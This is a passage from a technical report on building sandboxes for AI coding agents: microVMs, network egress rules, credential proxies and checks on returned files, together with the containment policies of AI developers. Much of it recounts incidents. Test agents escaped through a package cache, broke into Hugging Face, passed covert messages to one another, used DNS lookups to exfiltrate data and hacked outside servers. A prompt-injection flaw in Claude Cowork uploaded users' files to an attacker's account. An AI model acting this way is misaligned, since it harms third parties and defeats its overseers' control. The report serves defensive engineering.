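The boundary then consists of the network connections that deliver jobs and collect results, plus any remote-management hardware. The operator has to clean the machine before another customer uses it, which includes checking the firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware, because a change there can survive a disk wipe. Starting and cleaning a physical server takes far longer than starting a microVM, so this option suits customers who need a machine for days better than those who need one for 10 minutes.

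### Guillotine

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose building a similar separation into a single computer. Their design is meant to contain a powerful AI model itself, rather than the scripts it writes. They assume the model may be malicious and may study its surroundings for a way to escape.

An ordinary virtual machine shares processor cores and caches with its hypervisor, which allows side channels between them. Guillotine would use processors with two sets of cores, one for the model and one for the hypervisor. Each set would have its own memory and caches, and the model's cores would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory.

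To read a file, the model would write a request into a small region of shared memory and signal a hypervisor core. The hypervisor would check the request, read the file from disk and put its contents in the shared region. Requests to GPUs would work the same way. Ordinary virtual machines can often use hardware directly for speed, but Guillotine forbids this so that the hypervisor can monitor every exchange.

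The hypervisor could also pause the model, inspect or change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power. The design requires several other things that ordinary virtual machines lack:

- Before loading a model, the operator would check cryptographic proof that the hardware and hypervisor were genuine. People would also inspect the hardware regularly for tampering or unauthorised additions.
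- Developers would prove mathematically that the hypervisor's code was correct.
- Physical fail-safes would disconnect network cables or, in an extreme case, flood the data centre. Important decisions would need a vote among several administrators.
- The law would require potentially dangerous models to run on such systems. Each system would identify itself to the computers it contacted and refuse connections from others of its kind, so that models could not work together to improve themselves.

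Guillotine is a proposal for new hardware, so the coding service could not adopt it on ordinary servers. Its hypervisor would also prevent a model from creating new executable code in memory, to stop it from rewriting itself, but a coding agent's tests have to compile and run new programs. The service could more easily borrow the idea of checking every device request. Tracekit Box does something similar with network traffic. Its microVMs have no network card, and a program on the host allows or blocks every connection.

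### How many hosts the coding service needs

The coding service averages 69 runs at once. Five times that, or about 350, is a reasonable allowance for busy periods. Suppose each host has 64 virtual processors and 128 GiB of memory, with 8 GiB reserved for the host itself. If the company sets aside the full 4 GiB for every run, 30 runs fit on each host, so 350 runs need 12 hosts.

Most of that memory would sit idle. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the agent program used about 185 MB between tool calls. Tools typically raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and the highest peaks reached about 4 GB for a second or two. Average processor use was below 14% of one core. The company could therefore plan for an average of 1 GiB per run and let runs use spare memory during peaks. The table shows how the boundary's extra memory affects both approaches.

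| Extra memory per run | Hosts for 69 runs, 4 GiB set aside for each | Hosts for 350 runs, 4 GiB set aside for each | Hosts for 350 runs, 1 GiB planned for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 128 MiB | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 512 MiB | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| 1 GiB | 3 | 15 | 6 |

An extra 1 GiB per run raises the number of hosts by a quarter if the company reserves each run's full memory allowance, but doubles it if the company packs runs tightly. Containers are close to the first row because they share one kernel, while the position of microVMs depends on how well the operator manages their memory. Wu, Gu and colleagues found that allocating memory in large blocks, which virtual machines often do for speed, wasted an average of 23.3% in coding tasks. For a run that uses 1 GiB, that is about 240 MiB, not counting the guest's kernel and duplicate disk data.

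The workload can affect memory use more than the isolation boundary does. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), containers for lighter, general tasks peaked at about 200 MB of memory each, so 512 of them needed about 100 GB.

Packing runs tightly makes the guarantee on resource limits harder to keep. With 120 runs on a host, about 25 simultaneous peaks of 4 GiB would use up the memory, even if every other run were idle. In tests of *TenonAgent* (2026) on Firecracker hosts with 8–16 GB of memory, only 20–70% of attempts succeeded when nothing managed the peaks. All succeeded when the system took memory back from idle microVMs and limited how many tools ran at once. Some tools then have to wait, which uses up part of a run's 10 minutes.

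Processors need similar care, because two virtual processors often share one physical core. Huang and colleagues found that background work slowed time-sensitive tasks by 45.2%. Giving the background work lower priority and keeping it off cores that time-sensitive tasks were using reduced the slowdown to 17.3%.

With a separate machine for each customer, the company would need at least 100 machines if the 350 runs belonged to 100 customers, compared with 15 in the most expensive case in the table.

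### From guarantees to a boundary

The coding service must keep hostile customers apart on shared hardware, so it should run each job in a new microVM on physical servers rather than inside rented virtual machines. Reserving the full 4 GiB for each run would take 13 to 15 hosts at busy times, only one to three more than containers would need. If the company can rent only virtual machines, it could give each customer a separate one and run containers or gVisor inside it. The cloud provider's hypervisor would then keep customers apart.

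| Guarantee | Suitable boundary | What the builder still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No run can alter the host | A process sandbox against accidents on a developer's own computer; a microVM against attackers on a shared server | Avoid shared folders, or accept that code can change what is in them |
| No run can read another customer's data | A microVM, or a separate machine if the customer accepts no leakage through shared hardware | Keep customers' files out of shared storage and limit timing leaks |
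| Only downloads from the registry | Any, though a microVM without a network card leaves the fewest routes out | Decide which traffic may pass |
| No lasting credential inside | Any | Keep keys out of the files and settings copied in |
| Fixed limits on processors, memory, disk and time | A container or anything stronger | Set aside enough memory for peaks and control the sharing of processor cores |
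| Nothing reaches a later run | A new container or microVM for each run, started from a read-only image | Protect shared package stores, and clean any physical machine before reuse |
| Returned files cannot run or point elsewhere | None provides this | Check the files on the host |
| A record the run cannot change | Any for connections and returned files; gVisor or a process sandbox makes commands easier to record from outside | In a microVM, send records of commands out as they happen, and accept that a run could stop the recorder |

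## Closing the network and protecting credentials and outputs

A microVM protects the host, but code inside it can still attack any other computer the sandbox lets it contact. If the code takes over a service on that computer, it gains the service's data and connections, so one permitted destination can be enough for code to escape the sandbox even when the isolation boundary has no flaw.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

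In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The sandboxes had no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that agents could use the network only to install packages, through a service the company hosted itself. The service kept copies of packages and fetched missing ones from public registries, so it was connected to the internet.

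Agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and reached the internet through it. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find the answers to their test there. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Fortune (2026) cites Hugging Face's count of "tens of thousands of automated actions". Nobody had told the agents to do any of this. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

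According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested the sandbox beforehand. The separation between runs also failed, and agents that were supposed to work alone left messages for one another in the package service. At first they could do this without exploiting a flaw, because they all shared an account that could write to the service.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) explains that builders usually judge each allowlist entry by the data that could leave through it, but tend to miss that code in the sandbox could take over an allowed service and reach whatever that service can reach. The coding service has the same weakness if its runs download packages through a shared server. Few malicious packages will carry an attack on an unknown flaw, and OpenAI's models were unusually capable and had been told to look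 for flaws. But OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to have similar abilities soon.

### Refusing egress and listing what the task needs

The builder should start by blocking all outbound network traffic, including name lookups. A computer finds a website's address by sending the site's name to a name server, and a program can hide data in that name. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report by OpenAI about an agent in a training sandbox that reached an outside chatbot this way, because the network filter did not cover lookups.

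NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends sending DNS lookups only to trusted name servers. A trusted server that forwards every lookup to the internet would still carry out any data hidden in them, so it should answer only for names on the allowlist. Tracekit Box avoids the problem because its microVMs have no network card and cannot make lookups. The host looks up permitted names for them, and it refuses private addresses and the address from which cloud servers get their own credentials, even if someone has put them on the allowlist.

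GitLab runs its customers' agents in a sandbox that always allows connections to four destinations, including GitLab's own server, whatever the customer's allowlist contains. If a job lacks the permissions needed to create the sandbox, the agent runs without one and the log shows a warning. Administrators can now make such jobs fail instead, but the setting helps only if it is switched on. The coding service should make jobs fail in this situation from the start.

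Next, the builder lists what the task needs from the network. The coding service's list can be very short because its agent program contacts the model from outside the sandbox and the company copies in the customer's code, leaving only packages to download. The list can also change during a run. In an example from Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), a sandbox can contact GitHub and the npm registry while the installer runs, and nothing afterwards.

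When code tries to reach an unlisted destination, Tracekit Box holds the connection for up to two minutes while a person decides whether to allow it. NVIDIA says one approval should never cover later requests. Asking a person each time could work for a developer at a laptop, but a company with 10,000 runs a day should refuse unlisted destinations without asking.

### What an approved address permits

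An outside researcher reported a flaw in Claude Cowork that let an attacker steal a user's files by planting a file with hidden instructions. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its allowlist included their address. The planted file also contained a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, which Claude used to upload the user's files there. The upload went to an approved address, so the program that enforced the allowlist let it through.

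Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry gives access to every function available at that address. When it approved its own address, it also approved uploads to any Anthropic customer's account. It fixed the problem with a proxy, a program that relays network requests and can inspect them. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to the virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere.

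Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. Ghosh argues for keeping such checks on the host, where hostile code in the guest can't reach them. Tracekit Box achieves both aims by giving each sandbox its own proxy on the host, so the proxy can identify the source of every request.

Some public services pass data on to any site. Ghosh's example is the Go programming language's main package download service, which fetches code from whatever site a package's name points to. An agent can use it to send a customer's code to an address of its choice. Tracekit Box does not prevent this, because it controls which hosts an agent contacts but not what the agent sends them.

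### A read-only cache and a second rule outside

The coding service can avoid most of these problems by replacing live access to the registry with a read-only cache, a server that holds copies of approved packages. Runs can download from it but can't leave messages or plant false packages there.

The company should fill the cache in advance. A download request can carry data in the name of the package it asks for, and a cache that looked up unknown names at the registry would pass that data on. A cache filled in advance reports that the package is missing without contacting the registry. It also hides download counts from package authors, which closes one of the hidden channels in Lampson's problem. The drawback is that when a customer needs a new package, the run fails or waits until a separate job fetches it.

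The builder then restricts what the cache can do and reach. GitLab advises blocking every function that an installer never uses, such as the administration pages, and limiting the cache's outgoing traffic to the registries it serves. It also suggests monitoring the traffic, which normally consists of short connections and small downloads with few errors. A connection that stays open, a large upload or a run of requests for packages that don't exist should raise an alarm. GitLab recommends protecting any internal service that untrusted code can contact as if it faced the public internet.

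In the strictest arrangement, the cache has no outgoing connection. A separate machine, which the sandboxes can't contact, fetches new packages and copies them to the cache. An attacker who took over the cache could read and falsify packages but would not gain an internet connection.

Finally, the builder enforces the same limits again outside the sandbox, because code that takes over a machine can change any rule stored on it. A firewall that the company manages from a separate account could do this. In OpenAI's incident, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox, but the outer network controls still blocked its attempt to connect to the internet. However, they allowed traffic to the package service, and OpenAI reports that the agent got out that way. An outer rule with the same exception as the inner one leaves that route open, so the outer rule has to cover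 the cache's own traffic too. OpenAI's new rules for high-risk code also aim to do this.

### Keeping credentials outside

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude sent out cloud access keys in 24 of 25 attempts because the user's own prompt told it to. Anthropic says a human contractor would have done the same.

Only limits on the environment would have helped, either a file rule that blocked access to the key file or an egress rule that blocked the upload. All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in general.

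On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. Even the 0.1% rate would mean about ten successful attacks a day if each of the coding service's 10,000 daily runs met a single attempt.

In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) trace the problem to giving an agent a key, which it can then reveal as well as use. Limiting what the key permits helps only partly. For example, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a permission to send email does not specify the recipient or the task. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* adds that relying on a narrow token means assuming there are things the model can't do with it, and that this assumption may fail as models improve. Anthropic now keeps tokens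 where code in the sandbox can't reach them.

**The host-side proxy.** Tracekit Box keeps credentials out of the microVM by using the proxy that already handles its network traffic. If an agent needs a GitHub token, for example, the operator gives the token to the host and names the one address that may receive it and the one header (a labelled line at the top of a web request) that may carry it. Inside the microVM, the agent finds only a random placeholder, which it uses as if it were the token.

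When the agent sends a request to GitHub, the proxy decrypts it, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards it over a new encrypted connection. The guest accepts the proxy's certificate for the named addresses only. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in the request, the proxy blocks it. If GitHub's reply repeats the token, the proxy removes it. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes similar filtering and warns that it can miss a secret that a site splits into several parts.

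Ghosh tested Tracekit Box in October 2026 with 13 scripted checks on real hardware, and all of them passed. The whole test took 28.5 seconds, including downloading the system image and starting the microVM. In one check, a test server received the real secret while the guest had only the placeholder. In another, the proxy blocked a placeholder in the wrong header. These two checks took about 0.1 seconds each.

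Ghosh also fuzzed 15 parts of the code, feeding them large numbers of malformed inputs, and found nine flaws, six of them in the network proxy. The most serious could have sent a real secret to the wrong site while the log showed the correct one. Ghosh fixed all nine. The result supports Anthropic's observation that its standard isolation tools held up while its own proxy failed. No capable agent has yet tried to break out of Tracekit Box, and Ghosh has not measured how much the proxy slows traffic.

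**Short-lived tokens.** A proxy stops code in the sandbox from stealing a token, but the code can still misuse the token through the proxy during the run, for example to delete a project on GitHub. *Caging the Agents* therefore limits the number, size and destination of the requests its proxy forwards. The token should also grant few permissions and expire soon. Claude Cowork's virtual machine receives a token with reduced permissions for each session, and Anthropic can cancel it without affecting the user's own login.

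Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes another method, in which a sandbox proves its identity to a service and receives a very short-lived token. Many services don't support this, and code in the sandbox can still read the token. A proxy works with any service that accepts a token in a header.

**Secrets already on the machine.** A proxy doesn't help if the sandbox can read other keys on the host. The audit behind *Caging the Agents* found credentials in start-up scripts, project folders and settings files that any user could read. GitHub's agents need the compilers and other tools already installed on the machine, so GitHub gives them a read-only view of its files, with selected folders replaced by empty ones (*Under the hood*, 2026). This avoids reinstalling every tool, but the agent can still read a key in a folder that nobody hid. Tracekit Box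 copies in only the project, leaves out the usual credential files, and won't start if a remaining file contains one of the secrets it manages.

Most of the coding service's runs need no credential, because the company fetches the customer's code itself. The exceptions are runs that use a customer's private packages. The company could download those packages before the run starts, or let the proxy add a read-only token that expires after 10 minutes.

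### Files that run after they leave

Each run returns changed files, and trusted programs on the customer's computers may later run some of them automatically. For example, Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, runs scripts called hooks when someone saves or uploads a change. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that these hooks don't appear in Git's own list of changes, so a customer could check every line on that list and still run a malicious script. The table shows how the coding service could treat each kind of file.

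| Returned file | What runs it later | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Git hooks | Git, when someone saves or uploads a change | Never return anything from Git's own folder |
| Settings for automated testing | The customer's test servers, often with access to keys | Return only if the customer approves that file |
| Editor tasks | The code editor, sometimes as soon as the project opens | Return only if the customer approves that file |
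| Settings for coding agents | The agent program, often outside any sandbox | Refuse |
| Build files, such as a Makefile | Build and install commands | Return, but mark for review |
| Ordinary source code | The customer's tests and products | Return for normal review |

Refusing changes to agent settings follows NVIDIA's advice that only the user should edit them, by hand. Settings files can contain commands, and a flaw in Claude Code caused it to run one from a downloaded project's settings file.

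Tracekit Box decides on each returned file separately. When the microVM stops, the host receives the changes as a patch, a text file that lists every addition and deletion. The host reads the patch with its own software and checks that Git would read it the same way, because otherwise the host might approve one change while Git made another. The host then builds the new files in a temporary folder with the user's Git settings switched off, since those settings can start programs.

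A separate program, which the agent can't contact, checks each file against a set of rules and signs a record of the decision. The host writes nothing to the project until every file has passed. Files that control automation, Git or later runs also need the operator's explicit consent. If writing fails partway, Tracekit Box lists the files it has already changed but does not restore them.

A link inside an approved folder can point to a file outside it, so a program that checks only the link's location can be made to overwrite the outside file. Anthropic follows each link to its real destination before checking the path. The coding service could also refuse all returned links that point outside the project.

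Per-file approval can't make the code safe. Tracekit Box's list of sensitive files leaves out common build files such as Makefiles, although Docker warns about them. A coding agent often has good reason to edit these files, and customers will eventually run the source code anyway. Ghosh's example set-up for GitHub handles this by splitting the work into three jobs. The agent works in a microVM, a second job with no secrets then runs the changed code, and a third job, which may write to the project, runs none of the project's code.

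GitHub's own agents can't change a project directly. Each agent queues its updates, and automated checks process the queue after the agent has exited. The checks drop any type of update that the project's owner has not allowed, limit the number of updates and remove secrets from the text. The limit matters because an agent without credentials could still overwhelm a project's maintainers with pointless proposals.

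### Destroying the sandbox

Once the company has the patch, it should destroy the microVM. NVIDIA warns that long-lived sandboxes accumulate credentials, private code and leftover tools, which help an attacker who gets in later. NVIDIA accepts rebuilding virtual machines on a schedule, such as weekly, but that isn't often enough to meet the coding service's guarantee about leftovers.

Tracekit Box closes all network connections as soon as it begins to stop a microVM, so that no secrets leak during the shutdown. Anything the agent wrote outside the project folder is lost, because it was held only in memory. The company must also revoke any token issued for the run, because the token stays valid after the sandbox is gone.

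Destroying the sandbox doesn't remove what its code left on other machines. OpenAI rebuilt its package service in early July 2026, which deleted the agents' messages, but by 8 July other agents had found a new way to leave messages there. If a run manages to write to the coding service's cache, the company should rebuild the cache from a list of approved packages and their checksums, which are short codes that reveal any change to a file.

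## What AI developers require when models run code

Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of how they contain the code their models run, so the coding service's builder can compare its plans with their methods. Most of the evidence that the companies follow their own rules also comes from them. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), James Mickens, one of Guillotine's designers, praises both companies for reporting incidents publicly but notes that outsiders can't fully verify the reports.

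### Anthropic: isolation matched to the user

Anthropic runs model-written code in three places and gave its reasons for each arrangement in May 2026.

When Claude runs code in an ordinary chat, it does so in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's computer. Anthropic therefore has to protect its own infrastructure and isolate customers from one another, as the coding service does. Before launch, Anthropic spent most of its review effort on the newer parts it had built around gVisor, because gVisor had already withstood years of attacks.

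Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer and needs the user's files and command line to be useful. At launch it could read files freely but needed permission to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic expected programmers to judge these requests well, but users approved about 93% of them and were paying less attention within weeks.

It then added its process sandbox, where the agent works largely without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure measures interruptions, not attacks prevented or whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

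The sandbox has two weak points. It lets commands read files outside the project, which may include access keys. And a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs in it, so a persuasive planted instruction or a careless click can let a command run outside it.

Anthropic has also built an "auto mode", in which a second model approves or blocks commands in place of the user. This model misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Anthropic recommends using auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one.

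Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on an office worker's computer. The virtual machine is always on because users may not understand technical commands. In the first version, the agent program also ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside it could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent program outside so that Claude could still help the user fix the problem, and kept only code execution inside.

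Anthropic also moved the local add-ons that connect Claude to other software out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them have to communicate with programs on the user's computer. It now treats these add-ons like any other software a user installs, and lets company administrators decide which to allow. The code Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine.

### OpenAI: requirements and results

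Before July 2026, OpenAI ran each training or testing job in its own container and controlled the network separately. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of job before letting it resume. The company says this work was costly and delayed its research.

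In August, OpenAI published new rules in its technical report on the incident:

- High-risk or untrusted model code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
- Two independent layers must restrict its network access, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of computers. High-risk jobs may not reach the internet directly or through another service, although some may use a service that supplies stored web content.
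- Any supporting service that the code can still contact must not offer an easier way around those limits.

The report lists all of these under "Changes made", but some sentences under that heading describe unfinished work. The table compares each measure's status in August with what happened over the next three months.

| Measure | Status in August | By mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code | Required | In use, though OpenAI's test agents escaped from some |
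| Two independent network layers | Described as in place | An agent got past the network limits on 20 September, and OpenAI added two more blocks |
| Hardened supporting services | Under way | Test agents found flaws in almost every service that remained |
| AI agents that regularly attack the sandbox | In development | Running continuously |
| Tools for stopping a run quickly | In development | An automatic stop failed on 20 September |

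The September escape, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, began with a search task. According to ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, an Israeli news report, the agent had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a post. When its search tool found nothing, it looked for another way out and tested the one it found by asking the chatbot for the capital of France.

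OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within about 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it about three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and confusion over whether to end the experiment delayed a manual stop by another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

The coding service's runs last only 10 minutes, so an alarm that takes 15 minutes would arrive after the run had ended. People can also ignore a timely alarm. The blogger Alderson, who argues that "Detection is not containment", quotes Anthropic's August 2026 admission that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

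OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and described the new arrangements on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its frontier models now train without live internet access. They practise browsing in an "offline world", OpenAI's term for a large collection of stored web pages.

OpenAI also told teams of its strongest agents to attack the new system. According to the company's summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that were difficult to use or that the monitors would have noticed. The agents also found previously unknown software flaws and ways out of virtual machines.

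The agents also passed messages between isolated runs through a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. One agent changed data in a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and another measured how long data took to load. The September escape is stronger evidence of what agents do unprompted, because in these tests the researchers asked for such attacks and supplied technical information. In most of the communication tests, the researchers also suggested a channel or provided the method.

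OpenAI had kept some outside connections for performance measurements, logs and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that its agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services" and gained limited forms of internet access through them. The coding service plans to send a record of every command out of the sandbox, so its log server needs the same protection as its package cache.

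These rules apply to models in development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. Once a model is in wider use, its training and other controls matter more. Customers therefore can't assume that a released OpenAI product runs code under the same restrictions as the research systems.

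### Whether to require a virtual machine

Companies that make tools for agents disagree about whether a separate kernel is essential. NVIDIA's security testers list three mandatory controls for coding agents: limit network access, block writes outside the project folder, and block changes to settings files wherever they are. They recommend a virtual machine but do not require one. A process sandbox could provide all three mandatory controls but would fail OpenAI's rule for high-risk code.

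NVIDIA and OpenAI plan for different attackers. NVIDIA is mainly concerned with instructions that an outsider has planted in a project, and its three controls block the easiest ways to exploit them. OpenAI has to contain models that can find unknown flaws by themselves. The coding service also has to contain hostile customers, so NVIDIA's minimum is too weak for it.

Docker, best known for its containers, argues that containers suit code a user already trusts. It now sells microVM sandboxes for agents, so it has a commercial reason to make this argument. Docker's example is Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. An attacker got into the automated system that builds Trivy's releases and replaced the scanner with a malicious version. Companies that fetched it by its usual version label ran the attacker's code. The case shows that code from a trusted source can become unsafe without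 its users noticing.

### The SL5 draft standard

The most demanding published proposal is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for protecting AI companies from foreign governments. It sets out requirements for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that the research institute RAND defined in 2024. Version 0.1, released in March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and special hardware.

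The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion, several years and a state's infrastructure. The main asset to protect is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Thiergart and colleagues also treat models that try to copy themselves or sabotage research as insider threats, but version 0.1 has no measures specific to such models.

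The draft is an overlay on NIST's catalogue. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's grade for cloud services that hold secret data. The draft's requirements for buildings are adapted from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which governs rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence.

The draft sets different rules for code depending on whether it can reach the weights. Systems that use the weights directly sit in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the network. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively, so a sandbox for an agent's new scripts could not operate in the enclave.

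The draft therefore moves such scripts to the wider SL5 network, where experiments that a model writes may run without full human review inside physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. It doesn't specify how strong that confinement must be. OpenAI's August rules are more detailed, requiring virtual machines and two layers of network control for high-risk code.

**Separating networks.** The whole SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. Sites may exchange data over encrypted links, which must use at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. Anything brought in from outside, including code, must first be screened in a separate staging area. Thiergart and colleagues concede that existing screening methods can't reliably catch an attack by a sophisticated adversary.

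Hardware also limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so that stealing a model would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. The draft lets each company choose the limit. At 1 megabit per second, for example, copying 1 terabyte of model weights would take about 93 days. The method works only because weights are so large. Copying a customer's 1-megabyte project at the same speed would take eight seconds, so the coding service can't protect source code this way.

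No company has to follow the draft. Its acknowledgements name the heads of security at several AI companies, but this doesn't imply that they endorse it. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the aim is to enable companies to reach Security Level 5 within three to six months of deciding to, and acknowledges that current best practice falls short of that level.

### Scoring a sandbox

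Customers need a common scale to compare sandboxes. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, publishes a top ten for AI agents that includes unexpected code execution. Builders can use the list to check for missing defences, but it has no score for comparing one sandbox with another.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* recommends a scheme that does. It is a taxonomy of agent sandboxes that appeared in March 2026 and is still under community review. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over harmful actions, and records. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4:

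| Score | How the limit works |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces it |
| 1 | The code can ignore it, as with a setting that asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Software enforces it and the code can't bypass it from inside, but an operator could change it |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it and nobody can undo it once applied, as with Landlock and seccomp |
| 4 | The limit is structural, part of how the sandbox is built |

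A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely someone can adjust each layer.

Separate scores are more useful than a single claim that a product is sandboxed, because they show when a strong virtual machine is paired with a weak network rule. The seven layers cover most of the coding service's guarantees, but none is specifically about data left over from earlier runs or files that become dangerous after they leave the sandbox.

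The strength scale also measures how firmly a limit holds, not whether it is the right limit. OpenAI's July sandbox could have scored well for blocking direct internet access even though it allowed access to the package service that its agents escaped through. A Landlock rule scores 3 even though a flaw in the shared kernel could defeat it. A buyer should ask for the list of permitted destinations as well as the score.

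### What binds developers

In the United States, the main commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to check against. Builders will need to see whether those standards cover sandboxes.

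The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines, among its security measures for companies whose models could pose large-scale risks. The sandboxes are meant to guard against insiders and against models that try to copy themselves elsewhere or commit sabotage. A company may use other measures that achieve the same aim.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies comply with, is law. Under the version passed in 2024, the European Commission can enforce the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Neither the code nor the Accord's published deadlines set a minimum strength for a sandbox, and neither would cover the coding service unless it also trained its own large models.

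### Better sandboxes or disconnected testing

Security specialists disagree about whether better sandboxes can contain the most capable models, or whether developers should test these models without any internet connection.

The TechRadar article, by the head of the software company Coder, blames the July incident on poor construction and argues that it would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. Coder sells tools for running agents, so it benefits from that conclusion, but there is independent evidence of basic mistakes. Green (2026), a cryptographer from outside the AI field, weighs the arguments in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* and is scathing about how OpenAI's security team responded. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and did nothing. In early July, staff rebuilt the package service without fixing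 a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on a research cluster and were reading its cloud secrets.

Faster repairs and a faster response could have limited the damage, but they could not have closed flaws in the package service that nobody yet knew about. Green also points out that escapes continued, including the one in September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences.

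The security company Trail of Bits doubts that an ordinary virtual machine is enough. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes its finding that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, broke out so often that it "removed all doubt". Trail of Bits blames the amount of code open to attack, which even a simulated display increases. This argument is stronger against full virtual machines with default settings than against microVMs, which have few devices. But OpenAI's agents also escaped from virtual machines that the company had hardened.

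In October, 499 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking for models that can find and exploit software flaws to be disconnected by default initially. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), they also want an international body to set containment standards and developers to record and publish failures.

In one case behind the letter, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real companies. A testing partner had mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet. In one run, the model published a malicious Python package that reached 15 systems before it was removed. Disconnecting the environment would have prevented all of this, but because that step can be missed, the letter's default would also need a check before each test that the environment is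 offline.

The case for staying online is mostly practical. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* that a physical air gap would force research teams to work at the data centres themselves. InfoCom adds that he doubts the security benefit would justify the burden, particularly for a company that did it alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer says the system would be hard to secure because training draws on many different resources and thousands of researchers build and change the environments, but considers the problem solvable.

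Tests on the live web can also reveal behaviour that tests on a stored copy might miss. In a case ynet describes, Claude had to do a scientific analysis with a tool on a university's website. When the tool returned an error, Claude found a flaw in the site and used it to run the calculation on the university's server. Saved pages would have no working server to break into, unless the developer had built a realistic one. But the university had not agreed to take part in a test, which is a strong reason to build such a server instead.

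Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved most of the way towards disconnection. Anthropic ended live internet access in all its internal tests in October, shortly before OpenAI announced its own restriction. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports OpenAI's view that models don't need the live internet for training or "most evaluation", which leaves room for exceptions. OpenAI will keep the restriction until its other safeguards justify wider access. It still doesn't have a full air gap, because it needs some outside connections to run and supervise its experiments.

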